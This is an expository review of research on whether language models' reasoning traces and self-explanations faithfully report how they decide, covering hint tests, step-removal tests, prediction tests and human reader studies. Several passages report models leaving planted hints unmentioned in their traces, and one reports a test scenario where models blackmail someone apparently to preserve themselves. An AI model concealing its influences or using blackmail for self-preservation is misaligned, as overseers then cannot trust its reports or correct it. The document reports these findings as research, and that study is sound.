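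A proof also does not explain "by itself" to every reader. Tao mentions that the standard way to finish his argument uses modern algebraic geometry. He chose the language of analysis because that was his own background, and a specialist in algebraic geometry might have preferred the standard version.

The 2026 cases come from research mathematics, where a result can be new to every reader. Most questions people ask a language model are more like the one-dimensional conjecture, and for those a single well-chosen derivation may often be enough to both prove and explain the answer.

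## Tests of whether an explanation reports how the model decided

A proof can pass every check in Lean without being how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues examined how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They used attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a network influence each other and the output. The model combined features that calculate sums with others that work more like a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, its explanation was the school method: 6 and 9 make 15, write the 5, carry the 1, and then 3, 5 and 1 make 9.

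The explanation by carrying is a sound argument that 36 + 59 = 95, but it leaves out the routes the model used. Faithfulness, like validity, doesn't depend on the reader, because it depends on what the network did. A teacher can check the carrying by reading it, but nobody can tell from the text alone whether the model carried anything. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), a paper on models' explanations of themselves, points out that researchers have no true explanation to compare these with, and that many models are too large or too closed to inspect. Most tests therefore involve changing something and checking whether the answer or the explanation changes too.

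### Four conditions

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful trace: soundness, causal relevance, causal dependence, and completeness. Causal relevance requires each step to affect the answer. If a step in the trace for the triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm read "the third side is not 13 cm", and the model still answered 30 cm, that step would be irrelevant. Causal dependence requires the answer to come from the reasoning rather than another source, such as an answer key in the prompt. Completeness requires the trace to include every critical cause of the answer.

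The first three conditions compare the text with the model, but soundness compares it with the rules of good reasoning. Soundness would therefore rule out the engineer's report, which was a true report of a bad rule. Barez and colleagues want soundness partly because a sound, interpretable decision process gives people useful signals, which is a reason to want models that reason well.

Their examples suggest that they would lose little by dropping the condition. They describe three kinds of failure: rationalising a biased answer, silently correcting an error, and taking a hidden shortcut such as the lookup table. They classify all three as violations of completeness, so none violates soundness alone.

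### Planting a hint

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, distinguish two things that researchers call faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model decided. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the explanation, so the explanation has to come first. Claude's account of carrying came after the answer, so it could only have had explanatory faithfulness. Similarly, *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that altering a trace tests how the model decides once it has that text, not how it explains an answer that is already fixed.

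The hint test checks whether a model discloses a known influence. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question $x$, then asks it again with a hint $h$ that points to a different option, $L$. Only the cases in which the model switches to $L$ count. If $c_h$ is the trace from the run with the hint and $\hat{y}_h$ is the answer, the score is

$$P(c_h \text{ acknowledges } h \mid \hat{y}_h = L).$$

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues biased prompts, for example by always putting the correct option in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern but never mentioned it in their traces, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% when it pointed to wrong answers. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

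Later models vary more. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all the models, it was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5% for consistency hints. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did.

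These percentages depend on the method used to identify acknowledgements. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall acknowledgement rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Comparing his figures with Chen's is therefore risky.

Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it when they answer. A keyword search can't show this, since an answer may omit the hint for brevity, and a trace may mention the hint with no indication that it affected the answer. Still, anyone who sees only the final answers would miss most of the acknowledgements.

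The hint test also becomes less informative as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that the test works only if planted hints mislead the model, which happens less often with newer models. They quote Anthropic's statement in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 documentation that the company had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness.

A further problem is that a model can pass by mentioning everything. If its explanation repeats the whole question, it never omits a hint. Siegel and colleagues therefore check whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. They insert a word into the input and measure how far the model's probabilities for the possible answers move from $P$ to $Q$:

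$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|.$$

In one example, Llama 2 70B judged whether a text about four horses supported the claim that the horses were scrawny. Adding "joyous" before "horses" shifted the model's probabilities by 0.7, and the model explained that joyous horses are not scrawny. The score is the correlation between the size of such shifts and whether the explanation mentions the new word.

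On a set of common-sense questions, the same model did not mention 24.1% of the words that changed its answer, compared with 29.3% on sentence pairs like the one about horses. By the older measure, its explanations were more faithful on the common-sense questions. But the correlation was 0.083 on those questions and 0.411 on the sentence pairs. On the common-sense questions, the model mentioned most of the inserted words whether or not they affected its answer, so readers could learn very little from a mention.

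Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) used a simpler version of this test to compare 62 models in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, and found that larger ones were more faithful. They warn that this may be a coincidence, because if a problem has one natural solution and a capable model uses it, an explanation that merely sounds plausible to people will also be true. For 36 + 59, however, the model did not use the method that people find natural.

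### Removing the steps

Researchers can also alter the trace instead of the question. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, added mistakes to them, paraphrased them, and replaced them with filler such as a row of dots. If the model gives the same answer without the steps, the answer did not depend on them. A later method alters the model itself by training it to unlearn a single step. Researchers then prompt the model without a trace to see whether the answer changes.

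Lanham and colleagues found that the influence of the trace varied substantially between tasks. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, offer a reason to expect this. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each pass through the network can do only a limited amount of work. If $S_k$ is the text so far and $\mathcal{M}$ is one pass, then

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k),$$

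where $\oplus$ means adding the new token to the end. Only the text carries information from one pass to the next. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard each time.

If a problem needs more computation than a model can do in one pass, the model must write its intermediate results in the text. Claude could add 36 and 59 without writing any steps, but a model can't do a long calculation that way. Mathematical results support this for some constructions, which is good reason to think that traces matter more on hard tasks. However, this only implies that the text must carry something the model needs, which may not be what a reader takes from it.

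Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that starts with $C_0 = 1$ and continues by the rule

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}.$$

A program that writes down each number as it goes produces 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42, because $1\cdot14 + 1\cdot5 + 2\cdot2 + 5\cdot1 + 14\cdot1 = 42$. The answer depends on the earlier numbers, since changing the 14 to 15 makes the program get 44. But the list doesn't show the rule. Another program could add 10 to every number before writing it down and subtract 10 when reading it back, which would produce the list 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. This list would also pass a test of causal dependence, because changing an earlier entry would still change the answer, but a reader who took the numbers at face value would be wrong about all of them.

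A removal test therefore shows that the model used the text, but not that it used the text's ordinary meaning. Researchers have in fact trained models to write irrelevant traces and still answer accurately, and people who read traces often misjudge which steps caused which.

Levy and colleagues go further and say that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation, but their argument doesn't establish this for every trace. The first program's list stores exactly the numbers it appears to store, and a model's trace could do the same. Levy and colleagues leave open whether language can both store a computation and explain it faithfully.

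### Omission and misreporting

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses an incomplete report with a false one. No short text can list everything that influenced an answer, so a trace might omit the hint and still be right about the rest. They ran the test on three small models, with hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". In every setting, at least 80% of the traces were unfaithful by the test's standard.

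They then ran other tests on the failed traces. Replacing a trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. In the unlearning test, at least half of the traces they could test from Llama-3.2-3B contained a step that mattered.

They also measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the trace. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given question $x$ and trace $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the trace it produces. The direct and indirect effects are

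$$\mathbb{E}[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)].$$

The indirect effect compares two traces for the same question without the hint, so any difference in the answers must come from the trace. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero in all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces did not mention the professor. The hint had therefore influenced the steps, which then influenced the answer.

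These traces contributed to the answers, so calling them "unfaithful" is too imprecise. But an auditor still can't tell from reading them whether the professor's opinion changed the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 traces for each question, to see whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. If $n$ samples switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of them mention the hint, the chance of at least one mention among $k$ samples is

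$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

For the professor hint, one model came close to 0.9 at $k = 16$, while the other two stayed below 0.5. For less obvious hints, such as black squares next to the suggested option, extra samples made little difference for the small models. Zaman and Srivastava take the rising curves as evidence that many of the explanations that don't mention the hint are incomplete.

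However, the formula can give a high score even when few traces mention the hint. If 16 of 128 traces mention it, the result is 0.90 at $k = 16$, although someone who reads a single trace has only a one in eight chance of seeing it. If one trace in 128 mentions it, the result is 0.125, so a nearly flat curve may only mean that mentions are very rare. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the measure can't settle, for a single question, whether the hint influenced every run or the model only occasionally disclosed its influence.

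Their criticism changes how to read the earlier figures. A 25% acknowledgement rate shows that readers can't count on a trace to disclose an influence, but it doesn't show that the other 75% were invented. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but reply that any notable amount is still dangerous. They are right where a judge or doctor relies on the trace to reveal a bias.

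### Predicting the next answer

Simulatability tests avoid planted hints by asking whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of yes-or-no questions. In one task, a model decided from a short description whether a patient had heart disease and explained its decision. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient who differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

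$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

For example, if accuracy rose from 80% to 86%, the score would be 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. They helped least with moral dilemmas (6.0%) and most with diabetes (42.8%).

Part of the shortfall comes from randomness in the models' answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that one run isn't enough to tell whether an explanation is faithful, because both the answer and the explanation may differ on the next run. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have scored only 77.8%. The measured score was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

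Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

To test whether explanations help because models know something about themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The score fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points for other families. This suggests some self-knowledge, but most of the explanations' benefit came from reasons that another capable model could also have given.

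The predictors in that study were all models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested 28 people, using explanations by GPT-4. Hong and Roth used Grice's maxims to write four kinds of follow-up question. For example, they varied quantity by changing "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?" Language models generated three more kinds without the maxims. The participants predicted GPT-4's answer to each follow-up, first without an explanation and then with one.

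Participants' accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The largest gain in accuracy, from 76% to 82%, was on questions that added context, while accuracy on questions written by GPT-3.5 fell from 56% to 54%. Participants saw the explanations second, so practice may account for some of the overall gain. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction when an explanation was persuasive but irrelevant to the follow-up question.

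Model predictors gained much more in the same study, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, a model agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time. A high score with model predictors is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help people.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared what models write about themselves with feature attributions, which a separate program computes by varying parts of the input and measuring which parts affect the answer most. Hong and Roth turned the attributions into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the relevant text. They tested three small models on 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages, with GPT-5-mini as the predictor. The table gives the range of gains across the three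 models.

| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words, in a fixed template | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation by the model | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution that another model rewrote fluently | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential words, in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

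The fluent rewriting was much less useful than the stiff template that quoted a whole sentence. Reasoning traces were the most useful, but they may have helped by working through the passage that both questions in a pair shared, rather than by being faithful. Traces from Llama-3-8B raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy at predicting Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, and at predicting the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. In the study with Grice's maxims, where the questions did not share a passage, traces had no clear advantage over post-hoc explanations.

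### Explaining without knowing the mechanism

Claude's sum supports well the view, in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, that explaining an answer doesn't require tracing a mechanism. Suppose a girl works out 36 + 59 in her head by adding 60 and subtracting 1, then explains the answer by carrying. Nobody would accuse her of deceiving her teacher, who wanted to know whether she understood addition and now has good reason to think she does.

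If the girl starts making mistakes, the teacher will need to know which method she uses. Someone who carries may forget the 1, while someone who rounds may forget to take it away, and the two mistakes give different wrong answers. Prediction tests suit this view fairly well, because they don't require an explanation to describe the mechanism. Claude's account of carrying would pass such a test on any sum the model gets right, but it could fail if someone used it to predict which sums the model will get wrong.

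## Experiments with people who read reasoning traces

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps in a model's reasoning trace its answer depends on. They hired 80 native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree and gave each the same 50 questions. The session took about an hour, and high scorers earned a bonus.

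Each question shows a simple maths problem and the first part of a model's trace, split into sentences. Participants see a target sentence and have to choose, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal would make the model write something else in the target's place. In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target is "Each sprint is 60 meters." These are the options:

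| Option | Earlier sentence |
|---|---|
| A | An opening remark that James is doing sprints |
| B | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
| D | "First, let's understand the components here." |

The answer is C, although B looks right because it contains the 60 metres. Without C, the model's next sentence instead begins "So first, maybe I should find", which participants saw as a hint.

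Participants chose the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. A scientific background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. Taking the most popular answer helped only a little, as it was right on about 40% of the questions. On 25 questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, so they had a shared idea of how the trace worked, but that answer was also right only 40% of the time.

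Participants scored much higher on traces from DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than on traces from the other model, Qwen3-32B (20.9%). The Qwen score is below chance, which suggests that participants were looking for a different kind of link from the one the answer key recorded.

### What removing a sentence measures

Levy and colleagues found the correct answers by experiment. Let $q$ be the problem, $s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}$ the sentences before the target $s_t$, and $M$ the next sentence that the model writes. An earlier sentence $s_c$ counts as a cause of the target if removing it alone changes the meaning of what the model writes:

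$$s_c \to s_t \iff M(q, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}) \not\approx M(q, s_1, \dots, s_{c-1}, s_{c+1}, \dots, s_{t-1}).$$

They applied this test to 30 traces, two for each of 15 problems. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were on a ten-point scale. A rating of 2 or less counted as a change, 8 or more counted as no change, and they left out ratings in between. They could not test the sentence directly before the target, because the model would write it again.

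This is a clear definition of causal influence, but it isn't what most readers mean when they say that one step depends on another. The target relies on the 60 metres in option B, but deleting B changes nothing because the number also appears in the problem. Option C adds no information, but it leads the model to go through the facts one at a time. C therefore helps explain why the model wrote the target at that point, but it gives no reason to think the target is true. This fits the later argument in *State over Tokens* (Levy et al.) that a trace is not a log of past computation.

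Some of the links would surprise most people. In a problem about buying glasses at a discount, the model calculates a total of $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most participants traced this doubt to the step that calculates the discounted price, but the correct answer was the first sentence of the trace, "Okay, let's see". In another problem, deleting a sentence changed "16 divided by 4 is 4" into a sentence that takes 25% of 16. The test counted this as a change of meaning, although both sentences calculate a quarter of 16.

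The test also depends on a single run in which the model always picks the most likely next word. This rules out random variation, but it can exaggerate small effects and hide large ones. Suppose a model gives the original sentence a probability of 51% and an alternative 49%. If deleting an earlier sentence swaps these probabilities, the model writes the alternative and the test records a dependence. If another deletion lowers the probability of the original sentence from 99% to 51%, the test records nothing, although the change in probability is 24 times as large.

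For this reason, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that researchers should generate the rest of the trace many times from the same point and compare the outcomes. They also found that models often bring back a deleted idea a few sentences later, so they kept intervening until the idea stayed out. They used this method on a test scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, while sentences that set out a plan had more. A reader would naturally take the sentence about survival as the motive, so even with the better method, there is still a gap between how a trace reads and which sentences affect the outcome, at least in this scenario.

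Other evidence suggests that people can agree about dependence in the ordinary sense. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) labelled which steps build on which in 31 traces, such as when one step is a premise of another. Two people labelled each trace separately, and their agreement was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The labellers were four of the paper's authors, who knew the scheme well, so untrained readers would probably agree less.

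Lee and colleagues then compared such links with a causal measure from *Thought Anchors* (2025), which is how far the probabilities of the words in a later step shift when an earlier step is hidden from the model. On competition mathematics, this measure predicted the links no better than a rule that picked the nearest earlier steps. Careful readers can therefore agree on how an argument fits together without learning which sentences influenced the model.

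A vague question doesn't explain the score of 29%, because the instructions told participants exactly what would happen to the trace and the hint showed them part of the result. They had to predict how a model would behave after a small change, as an auditor might want to, and they did little better than chance. But the study doesn't show that people misunderstood the arguments in the traces, because nobody asked them whether the conclusions followed.

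### Traces that train a model and traces that people can follow

Developers often train a small model on reasoning traces from a larger one. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked whether the traces most effective for this training are also the ones people find easiest to follow.

Their questions were about events that happened at the same time. In one, a list of dated facts says that a woman worked for the company TDC from September 2004 to February 2006, and the model has to name her other employers in that period. The answer is Tryg and Alka, where she worked from 2002 to 2011. They compared four kinds of trace:

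- The raw trace from DeepSeek-R1 goes through all nine other employers on the list, then considers whether a question that asks for one "employer" allows two answers.
- A summary of that trace, which GPT-4o-mini wrote, gives the relevant dates and the answer in a few lines.
- A post-hoc explanation, also by GPT-4o-mini, goes through the dates again to justify the answer.
- A rule-made trace has two sentences. It identifies the time relation ("during") and quotes the facts that answer the question. A program builds it from labels in the dataset, so it is correct by construction.

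They trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Training on raw R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B, and the gain was largest for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B. Models trained on summaries and explanations did better than those trained on the rule-made traces.

The fuller version of the study, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), also tested rule-made traces with the wrong time relation and the wrong facts, followed by the right answer. These were the percentages of correct answers on new questions:

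| Model | Trained without traces | Correct rule-made traces | Incorrect rule-made traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |

Training the two smaller models on false traces worked better than training them on true ones. Results differed on other datasets, with correct traces working best for real search queries and training without traces working best for simple reasoning puzzles. Which training text works well therefore depends on the task, and a correct trace isn't necessarily a good one to train on.

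In the study with readers, 100 people in the United States each read five examples of one kind of trace, with 25 people for each kind. They rated each trace from 1 to 5, and at the end they rated how demanding the work was.

| Rating | Raw R1 trace | Summary | Post-hoc explanation | Correct rule-made trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
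| It helped me understand why the model concluded this | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| It had no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| It was consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The raw traces came last on every measure. Most of the differences were statistically significant, but the difference in mental demand between raw traces and summaries or explanations was not, which is odd for such a large gap on a five-point scale. Bhambri and colleagues call the reported figures medians, but a median of whole-number ratings would end in .0 or .5, so they are probably some kind of average. The broad result is clear enough, but I would not put much weight on small differences between the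 other three columns.

Both methods of rewriting a raw trace made it much easier to read. The explanations did well despite some strange content. The one about TDC includes remarks that the user seems satisfied with the answer and the model should avoid jargon. Summaries did slightly better on most questions, perhaps because they were short.

The ratings can't show whether readers understood the model. Two of the questions were meant to measure faithfulness, but they asked about gaps and consistency with the facts in the passage. A trace could score well on both without reporting what led the model to its answer. The rule-made traces scored 4.86 for helping readers understand why the model reached its conclusion, although the program that wrote them used only the dataset's labels and had no information about how a model had decided.

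Two of the same researchers later found a similar pattern with harder questions. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. In 56.5% of cases, readers found raw traces helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 83% for explanations written afterwards by a different model.

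Half the answers were wrong, and participants had to judge which. Those who saw raw traces accepted 75% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones, compared with about 60% and 54% for those who saw only the answer. Trace readers accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, so their results don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. With only 25 people in each group, the improvement could be partly luck.

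Bhambri and colleagues recommend that developers use traces to improve models and write separate explanations for users. Their results are a good reason not to give people raw traces of this kind. They are weaker evidence that reasoning and explaining differ, because a text that is useful for training isn't necessarily a valid argument. Readers also liked the correct rule-generated traces best, so on these simple questions the same text was both a good argument and a readable account.

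### Finding planted errors in six formats

Ratings don't measure whether people can use a trace to catch a mistake. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested this in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* with six ways of laying out a solution. GPT-5 generated all the solutions, which covered school mathematics, questions that combine facts from several texts, and logic puzzles.

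In one format, the model gives the answer directly. In another, the prompt adds "Let's think step by step" and the model writes plain step-by-step text. In the majority-vote format, the model solves the problem five times, and the reader sees one solution that reached the most common answer. In plan-and-solve, the model writes a plan and then carries it out. In least-to-most, it divides the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order. In the template format, Buffer of Thoughts, it retrieves a stored general solution method and applies it to the problem.

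To compare the formats fairly, Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six formats. They then planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in copies of some solutions, producing 42 faulty solutions to nine problems.

The researchers recruited participants through class announcements at their own institution and analysed results from 50 of the 64 people who began. Each participant worked on three problems and saw all six formats for each. Participants identified the important steps in one problem, looked for errors in another, and for the third rated how far they would rely on the solution and how easy it was to understand. Afterwards they chose a favourite format.

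| Format | Preferred by (%) | False alarms on correct solutions (%) | Planted errors located (%) | Reliance (1–5) | Ease of understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6 | 12.5 | 60.0 | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22 | 7.7 | 95.5 | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 12.5 | 73.2 | 3.37 | 3.61 |
| Plan-and-solve | 26 | 19.2 | 57.1 | 3.88 | 3.62 |
| Least-to-most | 22 | 20.8 | 90.5 | 3.52 | 3.28 |
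| Template | 14 | 17.4 | 52.2 | 3.54 | 3.08 |

Plan-and-solve was the most popular format, but readers raised false alarms on 19.2% of its correct solutions and located only 57.1% of its errors. Plain text did best on both measures and also had the highest ratings for reliance and ease of understanding.

These percentages come from small samples. Plan-and-solve was the favourite of 13 people and plain text of 11. Each person looked for errors in each format only once, so a format had at most 50 results, divided between correct and faulty solutions. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would fit 2 and 5 false alarms in 26 solutions, a difference that chance could easily produce. The difference in locating errors is less likely to be due to chance, since it would fit about 21 out of 22 for plain text and 12 out of 21 for plan-and-solve.

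The planted errors are a further limitation. The researchers knew exactly where each mistake was, but a wrong number in an otherwise clean solution may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. The errors also had to fit different texts, so some formats may have received more obvious ones. In the questions that combined facts, only the least-to-most and template formats contained errors. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts also changed the length and wording of the solutions, so layout may not account for every difference.

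They stress that the formats people chose as best for checking had the most false alarms. This is slightly unfair to the participants, whose answers to specific questions were more informative than their overall preference. Participants most often chose least-to-most for locating errors, and they located 90.5% of the errors in it. They most often chose plain text for noticing errors, and it did best there too.

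The students had more trouble saying which steps mattered. Their agreement on which step led most directly to the answer ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the format. The trained labellers' agreement was 0.92 on the same type of scale, but the questions differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, the students could often find a wrong step without agreeing on which step was most important.

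### Checking an argument and understanding a model

The studies seem to disagree about plain traces. Readers did best with them in the error-finding study, but elsewhere they rated raw R1 traces worst of four types and could rarely say which sentences in raw traces had mattered. Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as "plain". Lim and colleagues used solutions that averaged fewer than four steps, while Lee and colleagues divided traces by the reasoning model QwQ-32B on competition problems into an average of 456 steps. GPT-5 can also reason in text that users don't see, so its visible steps may already be a version tidied for the reader.

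Length also makes errors harder to interpret. A mistake in a four-step solution is good reason to doubt the answer, but a reader who finds one in a long raw trace still has to work out whether the model used it. Lee and colleagues found that about 80% of faulty steps in reasoning models' long traces had no connection to the final answer, usually because the model had abandoned that line of thought. Only 14.4% of faulty steps led to a wrong answer.

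The rest of the disagreement comes from the readers' different tasks. The studies by Levy and colleagues and Lim and colleagues both used GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Readers can find a planted error using only the text, the problem and some arithmetic, but to predict what a model will write after a sentence is removed, they need to know how that model responds to text, which the trace doesn't show. The scores of 95.5% and 29% come from different people, models and kinds of question, so the size of the gap means little, but we would expect a gap in this direction if the tasks are separate.

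A plain solution can therefore help a teacher who is checking the working but mislead an auditor who reads the same steps as a report on the model. This supports the claim that success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the other. The evidence best supports a distinction between checking an argument and learning what influenced the model. It gives weaker support for a distinction between a valid argument and a text that suits its reader, because short, correct solutions did well on both.

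The evidence for separate tools is mixed. Summaries and explanations were easier to read than raw R1 traces, which supports rewriting the traces for users. But errors were harder to find in most of the elaborate formats than in plain text, so a tool that reorganises a good short solution could make it harder to check.

None of these studies gave the same people both tasks on the same traces. A direct test would ask each reader to find a planted error in a solution, then predict how the model would answer if the prompt contained a false hint. If people who did well on the first task did no better than others on the second, that would be much stronger evidence that the tasks are separate than a comparison across studies.

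## What people's ratings of explanations show and miss

Readers rated the rule-made traces highly for showing how a model had decided, although those traces could not show this. This suggests that ratings are a poor measure of faithfulness. The result doesn't count against using ratings to measure whether readers found a text clear, and there may be no better way to measure that.

### Several good answers to one question

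Tan gives the example of checking whether the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The source text introduces the album in one sentence, and the next begins "It was released on July 1, 1997". One person might explain the verdict "supported" by pointing to the two sentences. Another might add that "it" refers to the album and that the date modifies "released". Both explanations are correct, and the first is enough for a fluent reader, but someone learning English may not know what "it" refers to without the second.

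Both accounts also omit some facts, such as that 1997 is a year, and Tan argues that everyday explanations always omit something. How much an explainer can safely leave out depends on the reader, as it does with the steps of a derivation.

This makes it hard to write one ideal explanation and grade others by how closely they resemble it. People who know the right answer also can't always write the ideal explanation. Tan notes that most drivers can predict that turning the key will start the car, but few can explain in detail why. Researchers have therefore mostly asked readers what they think of an explanation.

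### GPT-3 against human writers

*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations by GPT-3, a 2020 language model, with explanations from three collections that researchers had gathered from crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Two of the collections, CoS-E and ECQA, cover the same common-sense questions. The third, e-SNLI, covers pairs of sentences, where the task is to decide whether one follows from the other. GPT-3 received the correct answer and a few sample explanations. Three raters then chose between its explanation and the human one, or called it a tie.

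| Human-written collection | Samples from the collection: prefer GPT-3 / human (%) | Samples by the researchers (%) | Researchers' samples and a filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8 / 20.3 | 78.9 / 7.2 | 93.5 / 2.9 |
| ECQA | 34.4 / 52.7 | 45.7 / 44.5 | 70.1 / 19.9 |
| e-SNLI | 24.8 / 63.6 | 40.7 / 49.6 | 43.2 / 49.9 |

CoS-E's explanations are easy to improve on. For a question about the result of applying for a job, where the answer is "being employed", CoS-E gives the ungrammatical explanation "being employed applying for job". ECQA's explanation is better because it says that an application leads to an interview, which leads to employment. GPT-3 wrote that applying "can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome". Two of the three raters preferred GPT-3's explanation to ECQA's, even though GPT-3's leaves out the interview and adds only that having a job is good.

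An explanation that wins a comparison isn't necessarily good enough to use. When raters judged GPT-3's explanations one at a time, all three found the explanation acceptable for only 46.3% of the common-sense questions and 31.5% of the sentence pairs. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 write four more explanations for each item. At least one of the five was acceptable to all three raters for 79.5% of the questions and 51.2% of the sentence pairs.

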